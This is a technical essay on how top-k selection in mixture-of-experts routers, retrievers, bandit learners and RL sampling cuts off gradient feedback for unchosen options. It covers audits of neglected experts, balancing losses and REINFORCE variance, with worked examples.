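# How selection steps keep learning systems from getting feedback on what they never choose

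## How a selection step cuts off feedback on what it leaves out

Many machine-learning systems have a selection step, in which they score a set of candidates, use or examine a few and drop the rest. Some large language models pass each piece of text through only a few of their dozens or hundreds of sub-networks. Search-assisted chatbots pick a few documents from a large store. During reinforcement learning, a model samples a few of the many answers it could have written, and human overseers review a small share of what a deployed system does. Selection saves computation or labour, but it also limits feedback, because these systems learn mostly from the candidates they picked. If a system wrongly dismisses a good candidate, ordinary training may never reveal the mistake.

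A neural network turns inputs into outputs using parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The loss is a number that measures how bad an output is. The gradient gives how much, and in which direction, the loss changes when each parameter is increased slightly. Training uses the gradient to adjust the parameters in small steps that lower the loss, repeating this over many examples. If a parameter's gradient is zero on an example, training on that example doesn't change the parameter.

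### Soft mixing and top-k selection

The selector is the part of the system that scores the candidates. Gong, Sun and Li (2026), in *Principled Top-k Selection for Language Models with Hybrid Gradients*, describe it in a way that fits both document retrieval and mixtures of experts (network layers with many sub-networks, or experts, of which a router uses only a few for each input). The selector gives each of $m$ candidates a score $s_i$, and candidate $i$ produces an output $h_i$. A system that could afford to run every candidate would mix all the outputs:

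$$\hat y = \sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i h_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{s_j}}$$

This is soft mixing. The weights $p_i$ are all positive and add up to one; the recipe that turns scores into such weights goes by the name softmax. With many candidates soft mixing costs too much, so practical systems use top-k selection. They keep the set $S$ of the $k$ candidates with the highest scores and mix only those:

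$$\hat y = \sum_{i \in S} p_i h_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{s_j}}, \qquad p_i = 0 \text{ for } i \notin S$$

The formulas differ only in what the sums run over, but that changes the gradients a good deal. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Router Drift Control*, work them out for a mixture-of-experts layer. Let $\delta$ be the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to the mixed output, and let $a_i = \delta^\top h_i$, which measures how much a little more of candidate $i$ would raise the loss. Then

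$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i} = p_i\Big(a_i - \sum_{j \in S} p_j a_j\Big) \text{ for } i \in S, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i} = 0 \text{ for } i \notin S$$

The bracket compares candidate $i$ with the current mixture. If the candidate does less damage than the mixture does on average, training raises its score. The candidate's own parameters also get a gradient in proportion to $p_i$ if it is in $S$, and zero otherwise. Letting $S$ contain all $m$ candidates gives the soft case, in which every candidate gets a signal scaled by its weight. (A candidate with a weight of 0.001 gets a very faint one, so soft mixing has a milder form of the same trouble.)

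A dropped candidate's score gets zero gradient because a slight change leaves it below the cut, so neither the output nor the loss changes. The loss changes only when the candidate overtakes the one in $k$-th place, and it does so in a jump, which a gradient cannot capture. For this reason, *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), which describes a language model that attends only to selected blocks of its context, trains the selector with a separate loss.

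A calculation shows the difference. Options A, B and C are worth 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9, the selector scores them 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and the loss is the negative of the mixture's value. The "push" is how much each score changes per unit of step size.

| Option | True value | Score | Push under soft mixing | Push under top-2 selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.02 | +0.05 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.08 | −0.05 |
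| C | 0.9 | 0.1 | +0.10 | 0 |

Soft mixing raises the score of C, the best option. Top-2 selection makes the selector better at ranking A above B but gives C's score no gradient. With $k = 1$, the one remaining weight equals one whatever the score, so under this formula no score gets any gradient.

Gong and colleagues make the same point in general terms, and they also tested selectors on an artificial task with three known correct items. As the pool grew from 64 items to 512, the average accuracy of five training methods at finding the top item fell sharply. Any learner would lose some accuracy, since the number of possible sets of three rises from 41,664 to more than 22 million. But a loss that covers only three items at a time leaves nearly all of those sets unexamined.

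The "exactly zero" needs two qualifications. First, some systems compute the softmax over all candidates and then use only the top few. *SAS* (2026), a paper on selecting blocks of text for a language model's attention, shows that a dropped block's score can then still shift through the shared denominator, although the block's content doesn't affect the shift. In the example above, C's score would fall by 0.08 whether or not C was useful. Second, the zero applies to one token (a word or piece of a word) at one layer. As Jin and colleagues note, other tokens may still train the expert, so its training stops altogether only if it is never selected.

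### The dropped option and the selector each lose something

An option that the selector drops does not improve, because its parameters get no gradient. The selector also gets no sign that the option would have done better. *VER* (2025), a paper on vision models for robots, derives the second effect for routers, showing that when an expert is inactive, the gradient contains no comparison between the expert's output and the current mixture.

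A system can have one of these losses without the other. In the retrieval experiments of Gong and colleagues, the documents are fixed text and the language model stays frozen, so a document that is passed over is as good after training as before. The only loss is that the selector doesn't learn how useful the document is. In a mixture of experts, both losses occur and they compound. An expert that is passed over stays near its starting state while the others train, so its low score eventually becomes accurate. A comparison of the experts at that stage would support the router's choices, even though equal training might have made this expert the best of them. Giving the router accurate information about the expert's current ability would not fix this, because the expert itself needs training.

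### A learner that never tries the best option

The problem also occurs in learners that don't use gradients. Suppose a learner picks one option per round, sees exactly what that option is worth and keeps an estimate for each. The true values are again 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.9 for C, and the starting estimates are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. A greedy learner, which always picks the option with the highest estimate, starts with A and raises its estimate to 0.5, which widens A's lead. It therefore keeps choosing A and gets 0.4 less in every round than it would from C.

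The system's records would be identical if C really were worth 0.1, so no analysis of them could distinguish the two situations. They also don't show that the low estimate for B is correct and that the one for C makes the system miss a better option.

If the learner picks uniformly at random in 10% of rounds, the chance that it picks C in any round is $0.1 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{1}{30}$, so it first tries C after about 30 rounds on average. The wait varies widely, with a 36% chance that C is still untried after 30 rounds and a 3% chance after 100. Once the learner has tried C, its average return rises to about 0.87 per round, which is 0.03 below the best possible because it still sometimes picks at random. The average wait grows with the number of options and would be 1,280 rounds with 128 options.

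The bad starting estimate can arise by chance, even if the learner tries each option once. If the three values are success rates, C fails its trial with probability 0.1, and the probability that at least one of the others succeeds is 0.65. So in 6.5% of runs, C has no successes while another option has one. *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (2026) proves that a purely greedy learner never returns to an option in that position.

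Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, generalise this with the idea of a decoy. A decoy is a set of values, possible as far as the learner knows, in which an inferior option keeps its true value but would be the best one. For example, a world in which C is worth 0.1 is a decoy for the world in which it is worth 0.9. Wherever a decoy exists, a greedy learner that starts with one noisy sample of each option has a positive, though possibly very small, probability of getting stuck on the inferior option for ever. The theorem does not show that this usually happens.

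### Missing feedback compared with noisy or biased feedback

Random errors in feedback tend to average out. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of research on faulty reward signals, reports an experiment that flipped the rewards on 40% of questions. The language model Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards on 30% of questions were flipped. Biased feedback can do far more harm. In another experiment in the survey, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6% when a checker wrongly approved answers containing the word "python".

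Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, put noise, bias and absence into one equation. Let $p$ be the probability that a model gives a bad answer, and let $J$ be the rate at which the checker approves good answers minus the rate at which it approves bad ones. In their idealised model of reinforcement learning, $p$ changes over time as

$$\dot p = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

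where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the spread of the rewards. A noisy checker has a small positive $J$, and bad answers die out slowly. A misleading checker has a negative $J$, and they take over. But if good answers start with no probability at all, then $p = 1$ and nothing moves, even with a perfect checker. Better checking cannot help an answer that never comes up. Real language models seldom give an answer a probability of exactly zero, so the practical version of this barrier is a probability too small for sampling to find.

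The usual fixes for bad data, such as running more rounds to reduce noise or auditing the labels for bias, are therefore of little use here. The greedy learner in the example could run for a million more rounds and collect data only about A, and an auditor would find all of it correct.

### Full, bandit and one-sided feedback

How much a learner misses depends on what it gets to see after each decision. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the stock market as the standard case of full feedback, since an investor sees the next day's price of every stock, including those they did not buy. Under bandit feedback the learner sees the result of the chosen option only. A doctor observes how a patient responds to the treatment they gave, and never how the same patient would have responded to another. (The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed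 bandits.)

Under one-sided feedback, a learner that predicts "yes" finds out whether it was right, but a learner that predicts "no" never does. The standard example is apple tasting, in which a buyer finds out whether an apple is good only by eating it. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) gives the example of a company that learns much more about the applicants it interviews than about those it rejects from their written applications. This differs from bandit feedback, where the learner always finds out something about the option it chose.

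A system can still learn from one-sided feedback, but it makes mistakes in doing so. Devale and colleagues let the learner choose the order in which it takes $n$ cases and assume that some rule in a known set classifies all of them correctly. Depending on how rich that set is, the lowest achievable number of mistakes stays bounded, grows no faster than $\log n$, grows roughly as $\sqrt n$, or grows in proportion to $n$. In all but the last case, the share of mistakes shrinks towards zero. But these results are for the best possible learners, which sometimes say "yes" to a case in order to learn from it. They don't show that a system that says "no" whenever it is in doubt will do as well.

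Selection steps matter most for AI training and oversight in four settings, and the feedback differs among them:

- **Gates**, such as the router in a mixture of experts, get gradients that compare the $k$ selected parts with each other. This is more than bandit feedback, but it still leaves out the other $m - k$ parts.
- **Retrievers** are in a similar position with documents or blocks of text, except that the candidates are often fixed and only the selector can learn.
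- **Sampled answers** bring bandit feedback. Each answer that the model writes gets a reward, and the answers it did not write get none.
- **Human review** is one-sided if people open only the cases that a monitor flags. False alarms then come to light and misses do not. Lenders, who see repayment only from the applicants they accept, face the same difficulty, and Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, show that retraining on accepted cases alone can lead a model badly astray.

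### Coverage and exploration

Coverage is how much probability the data-gathering process gives to the options that matter. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure it for language models. Let $\pi$ be the policy, the probability distribution from which the model samples its responses, and let $\mathcal Y^*_x$ be the set of best responses to a prompt $x$. Their measure is

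$$\mathcal C_\pi = \mathbb E_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal Y^*_x \mid x)}\right]$$

For a single prompt, the fraction is the expected number of tries needed to get a best response, so a low score means good coverage. The learner that picked at random in 10% of rounds scored 30 before it had found C, and the greedy learner scored infinity. The hardest prompts dominate the average. For example, if a model finds the best response half the time on half its prompts and once in a thousand tries on the rest, its score is 501.

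Coverage matters because a learner cannot reinforce a response that it never produces. REINFORCE is a method that makes sampled choices more or less likely according to the reward that followed. If a correct answer earns one and a wrong answer earns zero, its estimated gradient is zero unless the batch contains a correct answer. When each sample has a one in a thousand chance of being correct, a batch of eight contains no correct answer 99% of the time. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) argues that coverage is both necessary and sufficient for training after the initial pre-training phase to succeed. An experiment in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) is consistent with this. On one hard competition problem, a model that had first seen the correct derivation soon reached about 85% under reinforcement learning, while the unmodified model stalled near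 10%.

The direct way to improve coverage is exploration, which means trying options that do not currently look best in order to learn about them. Seldin describes a trade-off in which a learner may miss good options if it explores too little, but keeps choosing bad ones if it explores too long. Slivkins and colleagues object that exploration can also be unfair, because the person who receives the experimental choice bears the risk while most of the benefit goes to later users. This objection is serious in a clinic, but much weaker when the options are sub-networks inside a model.

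### When the gap does no harm

Sometimes the options that the selector drops are useless. The greedy learner, for example, lost nothing by ignoring B. But somebody has to establish this with evidence from outside the learner's own records.

The gap can also close without exploration when options share structure, so that learning the value of one gives information about another. Suppose the learner knows that the values of A and C add up to 1.4. It picks A, sees 0.5, infers that C must be worth 0.9 and switches. Slivkins and colleagues call the general condition self-identifiability, meaning that knowing the true value of any inferior option is enough to establish that it is inferior. They prove that the greedy learner succeeds in the long run, whatever data it starts with, if and only if this condition holds. The condition is demanding, and greedy learning fails on almost all instances of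 several standard problem types, including those in which an option's value is a linear function of its features. It does better when each round brings a new input, provided that the inputs vary enough and a simple formula with shared parameters links them to the values.

Neural networks share many parameters across candidates, so training on one candidate often changes how the network scores or uses the others. This change may help or hurt, and finding out which takes an experiment. In *SAS*, selectors that got signals only from the selected blocks started out worse than selectors that got a signal from every block, but they caught up and finished about level across several model sizes. To make this comparison, the researchers also had to train the full version, which takes the extra computation that selection is meant to avoid.

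## Testing whether a network's gate neglects useful parts

Such an experiment is convenient to run on a mixture of experts because the experts that the router passes over are still in the model's memory. An engineer can switch them on and measure what happens, whereas a lender cannot see whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. The audit begins with traffic counts, which take almost no compute, and ends with a test that needs some retraining.

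### From a token to its experts

At each layer, a language model represents each token as a vector $x$, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its context. In a mixture-of-experts layer, the router multiplies $x$ by a matrix and adds a bias to score each of the $N$ experts, $s = W_r x + b_r$. As before, top-$k$ selection picks the $k$ experts with the highest scores. These experts process $x$, and the layer mixes their outputs with weights that usually sum to one.

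Every such layer has its own router and experts. The language model Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 of these layers, each with 128 experts. Each layer uses 8 of its experts per token, so the model uses only about 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters for any one token.

Because the router is a single matrix multiplication, tokens with similar vectors get similar scores. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, confirmed this in five models and argue that it explains the specialisation people observe in experts. An expert's share of the tokens therefore depends on how the token vectors are distributed, so a low share is weak evidence about the expert's quality.

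The case $k = 1$ needs a check before any audit. If the router picks only expert $j$ and renormalises its weight, that expert is the whole mixture, and the gradient formula given earlier comes to zero on every token:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_j}} = 1, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j} = 1\cdot(a_j - a_j) = 0$$

The router's choices can still shift, because the token vectors change as the rest of the network trains, but nothing pushes them towards better experts. Molavi, Su and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Select, Not Relearn* that keeping the original softmax probability as the weight avoids this but shrinks the expert's output. The gradient on $s_j$ is then $p_j(1-p_j)a_j$, which raises the chosen expert's score whenever that expert's output helps at all, even if another expert would have helped more.

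### How an early lead grows

The experts start training with random parameters, so their scores differ by chance. An expert that scores slightly higher gets more tokens, trains on them and improves, so the gradient raises its score further. Expert collapse is the end state, in which a few experts get most of the tokens and the rest stay underused. *Training Sparse Mixture Of Experts Text Embedding Models* (Nussbaum and Duderstadt, 2025) names it as a key challenge in training mixture-of-experts models.

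Kiselev (2026), in *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, reduces the loop to two experts. Each time the router picks an expert, that expert's score rises by an amount proportional to $a$, while all scores decay at rate $\gamma$. A temperature $\tau$ sets how random the choice is. The gap $y$ between the two scores then follows

$$\dot y = a\tanh\frac{y}{2\tau} - \gamma y + h$$

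where $h$ is any outside push towards the first expert, for example from skewed data. With no push, the gap closes if $a$ is at most $2\gamma\tau$. Above that threshold an even split is unstable, and the smallest lead grows.

With $\gamma = \tau = 1$ and $a = 3$, the first expert ends up with 93% of the tokens once it has a lead. If the data then change and push towards the second expert with a strength of 0.3, the first expert's share falls only to 88%, although the same push would have put the second expert ahead from an even start. The first expert keeps its lead until the push exceeds 0.42, when the traffic switches abruptly to the second.

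The model rewards whichever expert the router picks, regardless of how well it performs. It shows that the feedback loop is enough to cause collapse, but not how strong the loop is in a real network. Kiselev also trained a tiny network with two straight-line experts on a target with two different halves. With an outside push and no balancing, nearly all inputs went to one expert, and the error rose because one line had to fit both halves.

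### Counting the traffic

An audit starts by recording, for each layer, the fraction of tokens that reach each expert. *Beyond Independent Optimization* (Gor, Dave and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reference point as $k/N$, the fraction each expert would get under perfect balance. For Qwen3-30B-A3B this is 8/128, or 6.25%, so an expert that gets 0.1% of tokens receives about a sixtieth of the balanced fraction. Some software instead reports each expert's share $f_i$ of all the routing slots. Those shares add up to one, so the reference is $1/N$.

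Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Routing Testbed*, condense the shares into one number for utilisation:

$$U = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\min\!\Big(f_i, \frac1N\Big)$$

It equals one under perfect balance and 0.5 if half the experts split all the traffic evenly.

The choice of tokens matters as much as the formula, because an expert that handles Thai will look idle on English text. Each layer also needs its own count, since an average can hide a collapsed layer. *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Routing in Visual Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that several layers of an image generator were deeply deadlocked late in training, although some others had regained activity during warm-up. The counts should also cover both the prompt and the generated text. Wang and colleagues found that unrelated prompts can activate almost the same experts in deeper layers while the model processes them,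 but the experts idle at that stage matter once the model starts generating text.

The next step is to compute the routing entropy $H$, which measures how evenly a set of weights $w_i$ is spread, and the effective number of experts. Hussamuddin and Fayyaz (2026), in *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts*, use

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \log w_i, \qquad N_{\text{eff}} = e^{H\log N}$$

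$H$ is zero when one expert has all the weight and one when all experts have equal weight. For four experts with weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, $H$ is 0.68 and the effective number of experts is about 2.6.

An auditor can apply these formulas to each input's weights and average the results, or apply them to the total traffic, and the two results can differ widely. Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, note that individual inputs can each concentrate on a few experts while the total load stays balanced. If a router sends each token almost entirely to one expert but spreads the tokens evenly over all $N$ experts, the per-input figure is close to 1 and the total figure is close to $N$. Such a router is specialised, whereas a collapsed router has low values for both figures.

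### Forcing inputs through neglected experts

To learn whether an idle expert would have been useful, the auditor has to override the router to use that expert, run the model and compare the losses. Traffic counts cannot show this because they only record how often the router chose each expert.

Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, did this with four openly available models. They started from the models' own correct solutions to hard mathematics problems. At each token they drew 32 alternative sets of $k$ experts, ran the rest of the model with each set, and recorded the probability the model gave to the solution's next token. For most tokens the choice of experts hardly mattered, because nearly every set gave the right token a probability above 90%. The table covers the "fragile" tokens, for which the alternative sets gave the right token an average probability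 of 50% or less. All figures come from the last mixture-of-experts layer.

| Model | Experts used | Fragile tokens | Router's set was best of 33 | Probability, router's set | Probability, best set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 6.9% | 0.8% | 40.2% | 60.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4 of 32 | 12.8% | 1.8% | 26.2% | 38.1% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64, plus 2 always on | 11.9% | 0.6% | 42.6% | 67.5% |
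| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 of 64 | 14.8% | 6.4% | 57.3% | 78.1% |

A set drawn at random would rank first about 3% of the time, and three of the four routers did worse than that. But the last column overstates what a better router could gain, because it is based on the set that proved best once the correct token was known. The highest of 32 varied results will usually beat a single result, even if the router chose as well as possible in advance. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the router's set ranked in the top ten 37% of the time, compared with 30% by chance, so it was slightly better than average though seldom the best.

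To test whether a router could learn to choose better sets of experts, Yoon and colleagues retrained only the last layer's router, which holds less than 0.001% of the parameters, to favour the sets that had lowered the loss. Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-20B then became slightly more likely to solve competition problems within a given number of attempts, so some of the misrouting can be fixed without changing any expert. However, on the fragile tokens of the original solutions, the average probability of the right token fell from 37.5% to 35.0% with the new router's sets.

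Yoon and colleagues drew their alternative experts from the 32 with the highest scores for each token. That includes every expert in GPT-OSS-20B, but it leaves out 96 of the 128 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, the ones most likely to be neglected. A more suitable test for neglect replaces the lowest-weighted selected expert with a specific idle one, on tokens chosen beforehand, and compares the average loss with and without the swap. Fixing the swap in advance removes the advantage of hindsight.

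The swap should also leave everything else as it was in training, including the number of experts used. In the 2025 paper *Training Matryoshka Mixture-of-Experts for Elastic Inference-Time Expert Utilization*, a model trained with six experts per layer averaged 57.0 on seven benchmarks when it used six and 45.4 when it used one. A model trained with one expert averaged 54.2, so most of the drop came from the mismatch with training.

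The scale of the weights matters too. OLMoE-1B-7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite use raw softmax probabilities as weights, so the selected experts' weights add up to well below one. If an auditor blocks some experts and recomputes the softmax, every remaining weight grows. *What We Keep of What We Forget* (2026) tested this on models with some experts removed. Rerouting tokens with the enlarged weights did worse than replacing the missing experts with a constant output in all six settings, but rerouting at the original scale did better than the constant. An auditor who overlooked the scale would have blamed the substitute experts for the poor results.

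### Training an expert before judging it

A neglected expert will usually fail the forced-routing test because it has had much less training than its competitors. Its failure is therefore weak evidence of how well it could perform after comparable training, which is what the auditor needs to know.

To test a neglected expert fairly, the auditor makes two copies of the model. In one copy, the auditor sends a fixed set of tokens through the neglected expert for a fixed number of steps and updates only that expert. In the other, the auditor does the same with an expert that the router already uses, with the same tokens and number of steps. The auditor then compares the copies on fresh tokens. The second copy is necessary because extra training would probably lower the loss whichever expert received it.

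Suppose the loss is 2.1 with the router's usual choice and 3.4 with the neglected expert. After training, the loss is 1.9 in the copy that trained the neglected expert and 2.0 in the other copy. An auditor who compared only the losses before training would have discarded the expert that achieved the lower loss after training.

A negative result is harder to interpret because it applies only to the tokens and the amount of training that the auditor chose. An expert trained on a random mixture of text may duplicate other experts, even though it might have done well on a narrower set of tokens, such as those on which the model's loss is highest.

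### What balancing can repair

Most developers try to prevent collapse during training. The common tool is a balancing loss, an extra term that penalises uneven traffic:

$$R = \lambda N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\,\bar p_i$$

Here $f_i$ is expert $i$'s share of the routing slots in a batch, $\bar p_i$ is its average probability in the batch under a softmax over all $N$ experts, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With four experts and $\lambda = 1$, the penalty is 1 for an even split and 4 for complete collapse onto one expert. If the values of $f_i$ and $\bar p_i$ are both 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 across the four experts, the penalty is 2.08.

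The shares $f_i$ are counts, which have no useful gradient, so training treats them as fixed. For a token $t$ in a batch of $n$ tokens, the gradient is then

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial s_{ti}} = \frac{\lambda N}{n}\,p_{ti}\Big(f_i - \sum_{j=1}^{N} p_{tj} f_j\Big)$$

Training lowers the scores of busy experts and raises those of idle ones, including experts outside the top $k$, which the main loss never reaches. But the formula doesn't include the experts' outputs, so replacing an idle but promising expert with one that produced random numbers would leave this gradient unchanged. Yoon and colleagues conclude more generally that balancing changes which experts get tried across a batch, but doesn't indicate which expert would have lowered the loss on a given token.

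Bias-based balancing, which the language model DeepSeek-V3 uses, adds an adjustable number to each expert's score before the top-$k$ choice. After each batch, the training program raises the number for underused experts and lowers it for overused ones. This avoids adding a term to the loss, but the adjustment again depends only on how often each expert is used. To compare the selected experts with the unselected ones, a method has to estimate what the unselected experts would have contributed. SparseMixer, Default MoE and hybrid gradients try to do this in different ways.

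Balancing is still valuable because an expert that gets tokens also gets trained. In an image-classification experiment, *E = T*H/(O+B)* (2026) reports that the number of dead experts fell from 12 after 10 rounds of training to 4 after 80. The balancing loss sent tokens to idle experts, which then improved and began to attract tokens without help. Experts revived in every condition that included the balancing loss, and the four other mechanisms compared were unnecessary. But in Kiselev's small network, weak penalties barely changed the collapse, while penalties above a threshold reduced both the imbalance and the error.

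Balancing can also go too far. Falke and colleagues built a test in which they knew what good routing looked like. They used Wikipedia articles in eight languages with different scripts and a model with 32 experts that sent each token to four of them, so each language could have four experts of its own. Across 98 configurations of four balancing methods, stronger balancing raised utilisation but left experts with more mixed traffic. The amount of text balanced at once mattered, while the choice of method made little difference. If traffic must balance within a single German article, German tokens have to go to all 32 experts, including those that would do better to specialise in Thai.

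Wang and colleagues offer a possible mechanism for this. They prove, in a simplified setting, that a balancing loss makes the router ignore whatever the tokens in a batch have in common. When the batch is small and covers one topic, the router may lose the information it needs for specialisation.

Falke and colleagues then trained larger models, with 9.6 billion parameters, and balanced the traffic over 4, 16 or 64 text sequences. The loss was substantially lower when they balanced over more sequences, but utilisation was about 0.96 in every run, so an audit that measured only utilisation would have missed the difference.

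### How quickly a suppressed expert recovers

Recovery can be slow even when a suppressed expert has become the better choice. Xu and colleagues analyse soft routing between two experts. If $p$ is the probability of the suppressed expert and $\Delta$ is its advantage over the other, then

$$\dot p = 2p^2(1-p)^2\,\Delta$$

The probability $p$ enters squared because a small $p$ slows recovery in two ways. The gradient on the expert's score is proportional to $p$, and a change in the score barely changes the probability when $p$ is small. With a steady advantage, an expert that starts at 0.1% takes about ten times as long to recover as one that starts at 1%. With more than two experts, differences among the others can make recovery considerably faster. Top-$k$ selection is worse, because an expert below the cut gets no gradient of this kind.

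The same researchers tested recovery in small language models with six layers and eight experts per layer. The router used two experts for each token. They trained the models on news text without a balancing loss. In a middle layer, they then cut a working expert's average routing probability to between 0.5% and 4% and trained for another 1,024 steps. They counted the expert as recovered once that average reached 5% at two consecutive checks. Over 16 pairs of runs, the average recovery time was 796 steps, counting failures as 1,024 steps.

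In the other half of each pair, the researchers removed one part of the router's gradient: the difference between the signals to the suppressed expert and to its strongest rival, on the class of news the suppressed expert had favoured most. Recovery then took 44 steps longer (95% confidence interval 31 to 58). With a cap on the number of tokens per expert, the delay was 59 steps over eight pairs. In both settings, the proportion that recovered in time fell by 8.6 percentage points.

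The comparison between experts therefore helps a suppressed expert return, although removing this part of the comparison delayed recovery by only 6 to 7%. These experts had also learned something before the researchers suppressed them. An expert that never trained would lack that advantage, so it would probably take longer than these did.

### When neglect costs nothing measurable

Hussamuddin and Fayyaz studied a classifier that recognises four emotions from text, speech and motion-capture data. Its router used a soft mixture of seven experts and was trained on 3,838 examples with no balancing loss. It used an average of 1.88 effective experts per input, which is consistent with either healthy specialisation or collapse. The total traffic to each expert suggested collapse. In the most extreme run, two experts were the top choice for 99.1% of the test samples, and three were never the top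 choice.

The researchers then added a stage that lets each kind of data draw on the other two before the result reaches the router and the experts. The effective number rose to 3.25, and different emotions went to different experts. Accuracy rose from 66.5% to 67.8%, a difference well within the noise ($p = 0.65$). The most collapsed run was also the most accurate in its group, at 71.6%.

Severe neglect did no detectable harm in this system. Hussamuddin and Fayyaz suggest that the experts were not learning complementary skills, and that with so little data, spreading the examples over more experts leaves each with too few. This is a good reason not to treat an even spread of traffic as a goal in itself.

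The result is much weaker as evidence that the idle experts were useless. The 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy ranges from a loss of 4.7 points to a gain of 7.3, and runs with identical settings differed by as much as 13 points. The accuracy figures come from six runs per version and the routing figures from only three. The repair also added parameters and changed the experts' inputs, so it did not isolate the effect of routing. A fair test would train the idle experts separately and then force inputs through them, which the researchers did not do.

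Kiselev's two-expert network also had an idle expert, but this one was needed because a single line could not fit both halves of the target. Traffic looks collapsed in both systems, and only comparing losses shows which one is neglecting a useful part.

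## Training through a discrete choice with REINFORCE and its alternatives

Balancing can bring a neglected expert back into use, but the router needs a gradient for the choice itself to learn which tokens suit that expert. Several estimators approximate this gradient. They differ in bias (error that remains however many samples one averages), variance (scatter between single estimates) and the computation they need, and lowering one of these usually raises another.

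### Deriving REINFORCE

Suppose that a selector samples option $i$ with probability $\pi_i$ and that the option then earns a reward $r_i$. The average reward is $J = \sum_i \pi_i r_i$, and its gradient with respect to the selector's parameters is

$$\nabla J = \sum_{i} r_i\,\nabla \pi_i$$

This formula is exact, but it contains the reward of every option. As Wang and Bui (2026), in *Beyond ReinMax*, note, $n$ options then need $n$ evaluations for a single input. The log-derivative identity, $\nabla \pi_i = \pi_i \nabla \log \pi_i$, helps because it puts a probability in front of each term:

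$$\nabla J = \sum_i \pi_i\, r_i\,\nabla\log\pi_i = \mathbb E_{i\sim\pi}\big[r_i\,\nabla\log\pi_i\big]$$

The right-hand side is an average over the selector's own samples, so a program can sample one option, observe its reward and use $r_i\nabla\log\pi_i$ as an estimate of the gradient. This method, called REINFORCE, is unbiased. It needs neither the other rewards nor a derivative of the reward, so it works even when the reward is only a pass or fail for a finished answer.

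In practice, programs usually subtract a baseline $b$ from the reward. The average gradient stays the same because probabilities always add up to one:

$$\mathbb E_{i\sim\pi}\big[b\,\nabla\log\pi_i\big] = b\sum_i\nabla\pi_i = b\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

Suppose two options earn 100 and 101. Without a baseline, the update pushes up whichever option the selector samples, scaled by about 100, and the difference of 1 shows only after a great many samples. With a baseline of 100.5, the factors are −0.5 and +0.5. The proof requires that $b$ not depend on the option just sampled. Gong and colleagues meet this condition by using the average loss of the other examples in the batch as the baseline.

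### When the good option rarely comes up

Suppose a selector chooses between two options, a good one with a reward of 1 and probability $p = 0.1$, and another with a reward of 0. The average reward is $p$, and its exact gradient on the good option's logit (its score before the softmax) is $p(1-p) = 0.09$. When the selector samples the good option, $\nabla\log p$ is $1-p$, so REINFORCE gives an estimate of 0.9. Otherwise the reward is zero and so is the estimate. The estimate is correct on average, since $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$, but its standard deviation is 0.27, three times the gradient.

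| | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | 0.09 | 0.000999 |
| Estimate if the good option comes up | 0.9 | 0.999 |
| Standard deviation of one estimate | 0.27 | 0.032 |
| Standard deviation divided by gradient | 3 | 32 |
| Chance that 100 samples all give zero | 0.003% | 90% |

The ratio in the fourth row is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. Reducing the error of the average to a tenth of the gradient takes 900 samples in the first case and 99,900 in the second. The estimator is unbiased in both cases, meaning that its average over all possible batches equals the true gradient, but in the second case about nine in ten batches of 100 samples contain no information.

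The noise also becomes harder for an engineer monitoring the gradients to notice, because the standard deviation falls in absolute terms from 0.27 to 0.032. In a batch without the good option, the measured scatter is exactly zero.

A baseline doesn't solve this. With $p = 0.1$, subtracting the average reward of 0.1 lowers the standard deviation only from 0.27 to 0.24. A baseline of 0.9 would remove the variance, because the good sample would give $(1-0.9)\times 0.9 = 0.09$ and the bad one $(0-0.9)\times(-0.1) = 0.09$. But finding that baseline requires knowing the good option's reward. With $p = 0.001$, the average reward is close to zero, so subtracting it changes almost nothing.

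REBAR, which Wang and Bui also describe, replaces the constant baseline with a quantity that varies with the sample and correlates with the reward, then adds back that quantity's average. At a correlation of 0.9, this removes 81% of the variance. REBAR computes the quantity from the loss on a smooth blend of the options, so in a mixture of experts it would have to run every expert.

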